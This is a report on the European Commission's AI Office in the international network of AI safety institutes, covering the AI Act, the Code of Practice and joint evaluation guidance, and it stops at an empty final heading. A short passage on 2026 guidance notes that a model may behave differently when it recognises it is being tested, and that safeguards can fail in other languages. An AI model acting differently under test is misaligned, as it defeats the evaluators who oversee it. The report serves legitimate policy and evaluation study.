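# The European Union's membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

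## What are the Network and the EU AI Office?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) is a group of government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models and compare their methods. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine of the founders are countries, and the tenth is the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, which takes part through one of its departments, the European AI Office. Like its counterparts, the AI Office evaluates AI models. It also enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, while most of the other members have no regulatory power.

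### AI safety institutes and their tests

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that researches and tests advanced AI models, usually without the power to make or enforce rules. Its staff try to find out what a new model can do, where it fails and how someone might misuse it, and they write guidance for others who want to run similar tests.

Most of this work consists of evaluations, in which testers give a model a fixed set of tasks, record its output and score it by a rule they chose in advance. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the launch fact sheet from the US standards agency NIST, lists "closed-domain" hallucination as one of three topics in the Network's first joint trial. To test for it, a tester gives the model a document, asks a question about it and checks whether the document supports every claim in the answer. If the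 document is a report on a flood and the answer includes a death toll that isn't in the report, that counts as a hallucination. After repeating this with several hundred documents, the tester can calculate the model's hallucination rate and compare it with another model's.

The rate depends on seemingly trivial choices, such as how the tester words the question. Experts from the US, UK and Singaporean institutes led the trial, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. NIST reported that small differences in method could change the results, and so could optimisation techniques (ways of making a model run faster or on less hardware). Two institutes can therefore test the same model and publish different numbers. This is a more serious problem when they are testing a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon than when they are testing its summaries of flood reports. A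 US government taskforce announced at the same launch was to test for risks of the more serious kind.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The institutes date from the months after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. By the following summer, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore had each established one, and the EU had set up an AI Office with a safety unit, Courtney Lang wrote for the Atlantic Council. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

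Before the Network existed, cooperation was bilateral. In April 2024, the EU and the US announced a plan for the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute to develop evaluation tools together. The US and UK institutes signed their own memorandum before the next summit, in Seoul.

On 21 May 2024, at that summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The signatories express a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024), so Lang slightly overstated it in describing the statement as establishing an international network of institutes. They list steps that their cooperation "may include", such as jointly creating evaluations and sharing information about models, "including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". Sharing such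 information is more sensitive when one of the parties is a regulator.

The Network followed on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement lists ten founding members (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The European members were the Commission, France and the United Kingdom. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia joined from Asia and the Pacific, the United States and Canada from North America, and Kenya from Africa. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but are not among the founders. Kenya is a founder although it had not signed in Seoul. France, an EU member state, has its own seat alongside the Commission's.

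The members set four priorities:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems, and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** working out common best practices, which may involve joint exercises and the exchange of results from domestic evaluations.
- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** giving countries at all levels of development access to information and technical tools.

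Each of the four is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so none of them requires members to share anything. The United States was the Network's first chair. According to NIST, US officials hoped the Network would help to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The EU already had a binding AI law by then.

### The AI Act and the most capable models

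That law, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It imposes heavier obligations on AI that poses greater risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. A smaller part covers the underlying models, regardless of how they are used, and the AI Office enforces that part.

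The Act calls these general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are a familiar example. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider has the same basic duties. It must document certain information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

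The most advanced of these models may also pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers of such models have extra duties. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), they must evaluate their models (including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and routes to misuse), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The duty to evaluate brings the AI Act close to the safety institutes' work, because the regulator needs people who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

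The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, describes how a company can show that it meets these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last is for providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code must still comply with the law. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while X accepted only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

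The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The AI Office had therefore been in the Network for roughly twenty months before providers could be fined. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

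### The European AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office before the AI Act had passed because it wanted preparations to start at once. The Office's legal basis is the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024 and refers to the Act throughout as a "forthcoming Regulation".

The Office is part of the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, rather than a separate agency, and works under that department's annual management plan. Its officials came from posts the department already had, and its operating money comes from an existing EU funding programme. Kroet (2024), in Euronews, called it a restructuring of the Commission's existing AI unit. Lucilla Sioli, who was already director for AI and digital industry,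 became its head. The Commission planned for 140 staff, some 80 of whom it still had to recruit. The new structure was due to begin work on 16 June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), which is why some accounts date the Office to June and others to January or February.

The AI Office started with five units, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* now lists six. Four have little to do with testing models and cover research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life science. The societal-good unit, for example, works on weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to EUbusiness. The other two units are more relevant here. The Regulation and Compliance unit coordinates how the AI Act applies across the EU and handles investigations and sanctions. The AI Safety unit identifies the systemic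 risks of general-purpose models and possible ways to reduce them, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. This unit is the part of the Commission that most resembles an AI safety institute.

From mid-2024 to the end of 2025 the unit had no permanent head, and Sioli ran it in the interim, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian retelling of reporting by Politico. The Network launched and completed its first year during that period. The post then went to Matthieu Delescluse, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Delescluse is a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a career largely in telecoms and digital policy. tportal noted that he had no direct experience in AI safety. The Office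 also had no lead scientific adviser at that point. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, whose brief includes model testing and evaluation.

The most detailed recent staff count comes from a Commission official, who told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI Safety unit and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. Other figures from 2026 are similar. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Tportal gave 37 for the safety unit. The Commission's web page still gives an older figure of "more than 125" for the whole Office.

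Sources differ on whether the Office's planned growth is settled. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people. Soares described the same posts as a Commission proposal that still depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Her account is more specific, so the posts are best treated as planned.

The Office is small for its task by either count. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 people; they had 72 in July 2026. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million the UK AISI started with, and found that at least two members of the Office had moved to the UK institute in 2025. These figures suggest that the EU was not the Network's best-equipped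 tester when it joined.

### Evaluator and enforcer

The AI Office's founding decision gives it the task of developing "tools, methodologies and benchmarks" for evaluating general-purpose models, which any member of the Network could also describe as its job. The same article tasks the Office with investigating possible breaches of the rules, including by evaluating models. The Office may therefore test a model to advance the science of measurement or as part of an investigation that could lead to a fine. Separate units lead on safety and on sanctions, but both report to the same director.

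Under another article, the Office must promote "the Union approach to trustworthy AI" abroad and contribute to international cooperation on both regulation and science. Its staff therefore come to the Network, a technical forum, with a standing instruction to advocate the EU's approach.

Both of the Office's roles were visible in the autumn of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. An institute with no legal powers can ask the same questions, but developers are free not to answer.

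The Network's founders set it up so that participants could compare test methods and, where they see fit, test results. One participant, the EU AI Office, can now also open cases against the companies whose models they test.

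## On what terms did the Commission join, and what part has it taken in the meetings?

The EU joined the Network through two documents, neither of which creates a legal duty. The European Union signed the Seoul Statement of May 2024, while the mission statement of November 2024 lists the European Commission instead. The EU's internal approval of the Seoul Statement is on record, but no similar record has been found for the mission statement.

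### How the EU signed in Seoul

Before signing a text like the Seoul Statement on behalf of the EU, the Commission asks for the agreement of the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states sit. The Council's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), a note from eight days before the summit, describes the Commission's plan to sign three summit documents, including the Seoul Statement, all of which the Commission classed as "non-binding instruments". Senior officials of the Commission, the Council and the EU's diplomatic service had agreed on a procedure for such instruments in 2017.

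The procedure has two steps. On 2 December 2024, the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate the closing statement of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, and received the final text for approval two months later, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). For Seoul, the Commission combined the two steps because the organisers told it late that they wanted signatures. National delegations discussed the drafts on 8 May and could comment in writing, and the Commission revised the texts in response. Ministers were to approve them on 21 May, the first day of the summit. The Commission could still adjust the wording in Seoul if the changes did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions".

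The member states therefore had a say in the Seoul Statement, and the EU treated it from the start as a political text without legal force. It is unclear whether they approved the mission statement in the same way. The Commission may have joined without a Council decision, or the relevant note may not be public. The Commission was using the procedure at the time, as it notified the Council of its plans for the Paris summit on 19 November 2024, the day before the Network's first meeting began. The Council's note on Paris doesn't mention the Network.

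Later documents differ on who the member is. US and UK announcements list "the European Union", and one American text counts the EU among "ten countries". The Australian Government listed "the European Commission" in its account of a 2025 meeting. No source describes any consequence of the difference. The mission statement is the better guide because it is the founding text. Under its wording, the Commission is the member and the AI Office represents it.

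The AI Office was involved before the network's launch. In July 2024 its director, Lucilla Sioli, and her American counterpart, Elizabeth Kelly, led a technical dialogue in Washington at which both sides repeated the ambition for a network expressed in Seoul, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue*.

### "Government mandated offices"

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". The AI Office fits the second label better than the first, since it isn't called an institute and a Commission decision gave it its tasks. However, neither the statement nor any other source explains why the second label was included or which members it covers.

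Several earlier texts had similarly allowed for bodies that weren't called institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) refers to "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". On the day of the signing, a UK government press release described the future members as "publicly backed institutions" similar to the UK's own. In September 2024, the US departments organising the launch invited experts from each member's "AI safety institute, or equivalent government-backed scientific office", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024).

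These texts show that the organisers never limited membership to bodies called AI safety institutes. The American phrase, "scientific office", would have described only part of what the AI Office does. But there is no public account of how the wording changed between September and November, and the texts don't show whether anyone chose "government mandated offices" with the AI Office in mind.

According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, the EU announced that its AI Office would fill the role that safety institutes play elsewhere. The EU therefore didn't need a separate institute, and its representative in the Network would be a body with enforcement duties.

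### What the mission statement commits a regulator to

The members call their bodies "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety. This fully describes an institute that only does research and testing. It also covers the AI Office's AI Safety unit, but not the unit that handles investigations and sanctions. The Commission thus joined as a tester of models. It did not promise to keep its testing and enforcement work separate, and the mission statement has no rules on how members may use information they receive from each other.

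The members also agreed to work "in line with our mandates", meaning the tasks that each government has given its institute. The phrase leaves those tasks unchanged, so joining did not commit the AI Office to enforcing the AI Act less strictly or give it any new power over AI developers or the other members. The Seoul Statement has a similar phrase, "in line with our governance frameworks", about how its signatories would use shared scientific findings.

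The mission statement does not define "as appropriate" or name anyone to decide what is appropriate, so each member can decide for itself whether to share results. For example, if the AI Office tested a model's ability to plan a cyberattack while investigating the model's developer, it could withhold the results from other members studying the same model without breaking its commitment. UK AISI could likewise withhold from the Office the results of a test that a developer had voluntarily allowed it to run.

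The verbs in the mission statement are also weak. The members "plan", "intend" and "aim", and the Network "is intended to be a forum". The Commission's article on the launch, reprinted in the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, uses the word "commit" instead, which overstates what the members agreed to. The mission statement sets no deadlines, budget or procedure for dealing with a member that does nothing.

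The Council's note classed the Seoul Statement as non-binding. The mission statement is almost certainly non-binding too, since it contains no obligations, but this conclusion rests on its wording alone.

### San Francisco, November 2024

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted it as a "technical working meeting", according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, and invited AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network. The members had already agreed on the mission statement. They were to discuss the Network's governance, structure and meeting schedule, with the US institute as chair. Later announcements contain no rules on any of these.

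The meeting had three tracks. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), published as the meeting opened, describes only one specific role for the AI Office, which was coordinating the Joint Statement with the UK in the third track, on risk assessment. This is the Commission's own account, but NIST presented the Joint Statement as the work of all the members without naming a coordinator.

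There is less evidence of the Commission's involvement in the other two tracks. One, on model testing, opened with a discussion of a trial test that other members had led. The other covered synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio or video. The members published a research agenda on its risks, and NIST listed more than $11 million in funding for the work. The pledges came from the US, Australia, South Korea and three private or non-profit funders, with none from the EU.

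The American and European accounts of this track also differ in emphasis. NIST highlighted a new guidance report on "voluntary approaches" to the risks of synthetic content. The Commission added that "normative, educational, regulatory, and market-based measures" were essential alongside technical ones. That one sentence in a press release is the only mention of regulation in either account of the meeting.

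### Paris, February 2025

The members met for the second time at the AI Action Summit in Paris, as the Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* confirms. They had planned to bring a roadmap for further work and shared principles on synthetic content. No published account describes what they decided or who represented the Commission. The Commission later mentioned only that the Network had carried out its second joint testing exercise in Paris.

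Kelly, who had chaired the Network as director of the US institute, resigned after the change of administration in Washington. Her departure left the position vacant, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, and the members did not choose a successor until July.

### Vancouver, July 2025

Before the third meeting, held in Vancouver alongside a major machine-learning conference, Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* that the renaming of the UK and US institutes had led to speculation about the Network's direction.

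The fullest account of the members' decisions is Yoo's (2025) interview with the head of the South Korean institute, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. The members agreed to continue their joint research even though their countries' approaches to AI were diverging. They also agreed that the UK would take over the leadership from the US after November. They discussed renaming the Network, but some members objected and the proposal failed. The official did not say which members objected, so the interview does not show whether the Commission was among them.

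Vancouver is the only Network meeting for which a source names the Commission's delegate. The Australian Government published a group photograph of nine representatives, including Sioli, the head of the AI Office, and described the event as a gathering of "Network directors". The Commission was therefore represented at the same level as the other members. The Australian list of those present does not include Kenya.

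The members published two pieces of work for the Vancouver meeting. Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated content, and Singapore and the UK led the report on a third joint testing exercise. The Commission attended the meeting but led neither publication. Its *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the Office as one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests.

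### San Diego and the new leadership

In December 2025, the Network met in San Diego, again alongside an AI research conference. The members adopted the present name, which replaces "Safety" with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". They had tried to agree on a change in July but failed. The UK took over leadership as planned, though the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* calls it "Network Coordinator" rather than chair. The announcement lists the EU as a member but doesn't mention anything the Commission did at the meeting.

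No source explains why the title changed from "chair" to "coordinator". THE AI had reported in July that the members elected Oliver Ilott, then head of the UK institute, as the next chair. By December, the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, and the announcement gave the role to the UK rather than to a named person. "Coordinator" suggests less authority than "chair", but the Network has published no description of either job, so only the name may have changed. The US and the UK are the only two of the ten members on record as having led the Network.

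The US institute, by then called CAISI, hosted the San Diego discussions, and the results appeared in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) is unusually direct about why the US takes part. CAISI's aims include promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence", and it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The AI Office has a standing instruction to promote the EU's approach abroad, so both it and CAISI bring political aims to a technical forum.

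### The India summit and Seoul, 2026

The Network planned to meet again at the AI Impact Summit in India. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, also from February 2026, listed the meeting's aims as comparing lessons, trying out evaluation methods on real uses of AI and agreeing on priorities for the next phase. UK AISI's account of the next meeting, in Seoul, mentions no decision made at the India meeting.

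The Seoul meeting took place alongside the 2026 edition of the conference that had brought the members to Vancouver, and companies and civil society organisations also took part. The Network completed its first best-practice document at around the same time, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members planned to agree on further best practices, particularly for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

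Individual members had also written papers on questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, and Canada's about which information evaluators should publish. The only one of these papers from inside the EU was about priorities when resources are limited, and it came from France, a member state with its own seat through its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The AI Office may have helped with the shared document or spoken at the meeting, but UK AISI's account doesn't mention any specific contribution from it.

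The Seoul meeting is the latest Network meeting with a detailed public account. No source names the Commission's delegates in Seoul or San Diego. Bertuzzi reported on 19 December 2025 that Matthieu Delescluse had been appointed to lead the AI Safety unit. His appointment came after the San Diego meeting, and no source shows whether he has attended a Network meeting since.

No official answer to a question about the Network has come to light in the European Parliament's records, which might have filled some of these gaps. The closest is Henna Virkkunen's reply about the AI Office's staff, and Pisonero Hernández's account does not mention the Network.

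### From safety to measurement

The UK government attributed the Network's new name to its "long-term priorities" and the "pace of AI development", but neither reason explains why "safety" was dropped. The South Korean official had described the proposal as following the name changes in the UK and the US. The news service MLex noted the missing word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. No source explains how the members who had objected in July came to accept the change, or where the Commission stood.

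The description of the Network's purpose changed along with its name. In 2024, the members wanted a common technical understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". In December 2025, the UK government described the aim as shared approaches to measuring and evaluating "the capabilities of advanced AI". It also argued that public trust would increase AI adoption, create jobs and help businesses grow. None of the announcements mentions a new mission statement, so the 2024 text appears to remain in place.

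Much of the practical work stayed the same after the name change. The first joint test had already been about differences in method. In July 2025, before the change, the Commission described improving methods as a main purpose of the third test. Dangerous capabilities also remained on the agenda. Canada's 2026 paper, for example, advises evaluators to withhold details of tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

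A regulator, however, needs to know more than what a model can do. Under the AI Act, the AI Office must judge whether a company has properly assessed the systemic risks of its model and done enough to reduce them. Suppose a test shows that a model can find flaws in banking software. The score measures how well the model does this, but not whether criminals could get access to the model, how much more damage they could do with it than with existing tools, or whether the company's safeguards would stop them. To answer those questions, an evaluator needs what the Network calls a risk model, a theory of how a measured property could lead to harm in the real world.

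After the San Diego meeting, the Network listed the use of risk models as an open question. According to UK AISI, participants saw value in tying tests to concrete scenarios but noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. The AI Office cannot leave the question open in the same way, because the AI Act's extra duties for the most capable models depend on the idea of systemic risk. If the Network only measures capabilities, the Office will have to do more of the reasoning from capabilities to risk without the Network's help.

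The narrower purpose could also make the Commission's membership easier. Members can agree on how to run and report a test without agreeing on whether governments should regulate AI or how much risk is acceptable. A government that opposes the AI Act can work with the AI Office on measurement without endorsing the law. The Office can also use a jointly developed method when it checks a company's own evaluation. The Commission hasn't said publicly whether it sees the change as a loss or an advantage.

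## What did the EU contribute to the Network's guidance?

The Network has published three general texts on assessing or testing advanced AI: the Joint Statement of November 2024, a list of agreed practices and open questions from February 2026, and a best-practice document from July 2026. The EU has a documented lead role only in the Joint Statement. According to the European Commission, the AI Office coordinated it with the UK. The statement names no coordinator or drafters, so the public record doesn't show which passages came from the AI Office.

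### The six aspects of the Joint Statement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) is about two pages long and describes six "key aspects" of risk assessment. A risk assessment uses evaluations and other evidence to judge how much harm a model could cause, for example by helping criminals write fraudulent emails, and what to do about it.

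The institute's assessment should be actionable, meaning it should help someone choose safeguards. The members suggest comparing the estimated risk with criteria such as a tolerance level or threshold, which the assessor can set in advance. For example, the institute might decide that the model needs stronger safeguards if its emails deceive twice as many volunteers as emails written by people. It may also focus on the risks that are most severe, most likely or hardest for society to absorb.

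The assessment's methods and results should also be transparent "to the greatest extent possible", with allowances for safety, privacy and commercial secrets. In the fraud example, the institute would publish how it recruited its volunteers and what it counted as a deception, but might withhold the most effective emails.

To be comprehensive, a risk assessment should use several methods and connect its findings to real-world harm. An institute that measured how often volunteers succeeded with a model's help would also have to consider how criminals would get the model and what would happen if thousands of them used it. The members want these estimates to be falsifiable. They also want assessors to consider how AI might help meet goals such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

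A multistakeholder assessment draws on people from industry, civil society, academia and government, and on disciplines beyond computer science. Here the institute might consult bank investigators, psychologists and groups that represent fraud victims. An iterative assessment is repeated at regular intervals, before and after release. If criminals began to combine the model with voice-cloning software, the institute would need to reassess the model. A reproducible assessment is documented well enough for an independent evaluator to repeat the work and check the result.

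The International Network of AI Safety Institutes let its members decide how to apply this guidance. They "retain flexibility" to conduct and adapt risk assessments, and to weigh risks against benefits, in line with domestic and international frameworks. The Commission's domestic framework includes the AI Act. An institute without regulatory powers could use the same six aspects and end its assessment with advice.

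The statement sets no threshold and mentions thresholds only as one example of a criterion. It places no duties on developers and does not specify who should carry out an assessment, how long a "regular interval" is or who decides whether a risk is tolerable. It describes good practice in terms that governments with very different laws could all accept.

### How it compares with the Code of Practice

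The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice appeared nearly eight months later and covers the same activity in much more detail. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the AI Act. But companies that sign it make specific commitments that the AI Office can check. The comparison below uses *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

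| Aspect in the Joint Statement | Nearest commitment in the Code | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Companies define measurable risk tiers or other criteria and proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable | Close, but the Code makes the result a condition for release |
| Transparent | Companies give the AI Office a detailed report on each model and publish summaries where necessary | Partial, because most of the detail goes only to the regulator |
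| Comprehensive | Companies identify systemic risks, develop scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Close on method, but the Code covers fewer kinds of risk |
| Multistakeholder | Companies may consult experts and the public, and generally give independent evaluators access after release | Partial, because wider consultation is optional |
| Iterative | Companies assess risks throughout a model's life and usually update reports on their most capable models every six months | Close, with deadlines added |
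| Reproducible | Evaluations must be reproducible, and reports include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Close, with specific evidence added |

The Code and the Joint Statement differ most on what should happen after a risk assessment. A company that signs the Code and finds a model's systemic risk unacceptable must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risk again. It must also allow a safety margin, for example in case its testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. The Joint Statement recommends only that assessments "inform concrete decisions".

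Like the Joint Statement, the Code doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Each company defines its own risk tiers, so two companies could set different limits, just as two institutes following the Joint Statement could. But under the Code, each company must explain to a regulator, the AI Office, why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

The Joint Statement is broader in other respects. It covers "potential and existing real-world harms" of many kinds, while the Code's chapter deals only with systemic risks from the most capable models. The Statement also emphasizes participation more, whereas the Code includes interviews, surveys and community consultations in a list of research methods that companies can choose from. The Code comes closest to addressing the benefits of AI in a recital (an introductory clause) that encourages companies to reduce risks without losing useful capabilities.

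### Did either text influence the other?

The two texts agree on several points, but no source shows that one influenced the other. The timing would have allowed influence in either direction, because the Commission was involved in both projects at the same time. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter wrote on the day the Code appeared that the Commission had appointed them nine months before, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of their statement. That puts their appointment around October 2024, shortly before the Network endorsed the Joint Statement.

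The similarities also have simpler explanations. Repeating an assessment and documenting its methods are ordinary parts of risk management. The Code's commitments on risk identification and analysis cite the AI Act as their legal basis, and the Act predates the Joint Statement. The Network's members referred to the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Statement and work at the OECD and the G7, among other initiatives.

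The Code mentions the Network by name in its measure on identifying systemic risks. When a company lists possible risks, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts and other initiatives that the Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code gives the Network as an example of such an initiative, but no such endorsement is publicly known. If the Office had endorsed the Network as a source, and the Network warned that a certain type of model could disable safety systems in factories, companies that had signed the Code would have to consider the warning.

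In their July 2025 statement, the experts also urged the AI Office to engage "much more actively in international fora", because companies' reports would give it information that no one else had. They did not mention the Office's work in the Network.

### The agreed practices of February 2026

The Network's next general text, which came out of its San Diego meeting, dealt with evaluations rather than whole risk assessments. UK AISI's version lists eight areas of consensus. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and explain their methods so that others can repeat the test. Evaluators should match the test to its purpose, which may be to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should also check their results for faults, such as by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately.

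The other three areas concern how far people can understand and trust a result. Headline findings should make sense to non-specialists, and reports should include estimates of uncertainty. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili.

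The guidance kept the Joint Statement's principles of transparency and reproducibility. Participants agreed less about risk, and the use of risk models became one of five open questions. The others were what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be and how to test complete AI systems rather than the models inside them. The text states that participants did not reach a consensus on templates. It lists the EU as a member but attributes none of the eight areas or five questions to any individual member, so it contains no evidence of what the AI Office argued for.

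### The best-practice document of July 2026

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turns some of these principles into instructions for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers.

Evaluators should first define exactly what they want to measure, then look for an existing benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that measures it. They should avoid benchmarks on which all the leading models score too high to be told apart. They should also consider whether a model might have seen the questions during training, since it could then score well from memory.

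Much of the advice is about capability elicitation, which means adjusting a test until it brings out the ability evaluators want to measure. They might reword the instructions or give the model more time to reason. They risk adjusting the test to suit one set of questions and then reporting a score on those same questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, a team could use 4 to explore how the model behaves, 150 to adjust the test and the remaining 46 only for the final score. The proportions are a rule of thumb, and matter less when there are plenty of questions.

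Evaluators should then run a small trial, keep complete logs and compare a sample of the automated marks with human judgements. They also have to look for misleading results. A model may find the answers online, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. A model that never mentions the test in its output may still have recognised it.

The document leaves out several methods that matter to the AI Office: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and human uplift studies, which measure whether access to a model makes people better at a task. It also does not cover how to interpret results. The Code includes attacks on safeguards and human uplift studies among its examples of evaluation methods, and it cites automated evaluations as an example of the "lighter-touch" checks that companies run between full assessments.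 The Network's guidance therefore helps the Office with only part of the evidence it has to judge.

The document also did not answer all the questions from February. It left open what evaluators with few resources should prioritise and whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. It covered models rather than complete systems and did not provide a report template.

### Traces of the EU in the 2026 guidance

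The Network's document builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated testing on which the US standards agency was seeking comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The Network's document also refers readers to guidance from the UK and Singapore for further detail.

EU work appears in two places in the guidance. One is a footnote on whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It cites the Code of Practice, which requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test, and external validity means that the result holds outside the test. The citation shows that the Network knew of the Code and considered it relevant, but the guidance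 does not tell evaluators to follow it.

The document also cites an article in *Science* for its discussion of priorities when resources are limited. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, helped write it. They examined how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden. This matters to the AI Office, which has to decide how much testing to expect from companies.

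In 2026 the AI Office also wrote a post for the Network members' series on open questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the "EU AI Office Safety Unit" among the series' contributors. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting omits the Office's post and so understates the EU's contribution. The Canadian post refers readers to the AI Office on the question of which risks or opportunities an evaluation is testing for. The Office therefore probably wrote about risk models, the open question closest to its own legal duties, but its post has not been found, so its answer is unknown.

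It is unclear whether the AI Office also helped write the best-practice document. The Network credits its members without specifying what each contributed. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that Australia contributed through its AI safety institute. No similar statement from the Commission has been found.

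### A proposal to connect the Network's methods with EU compliance

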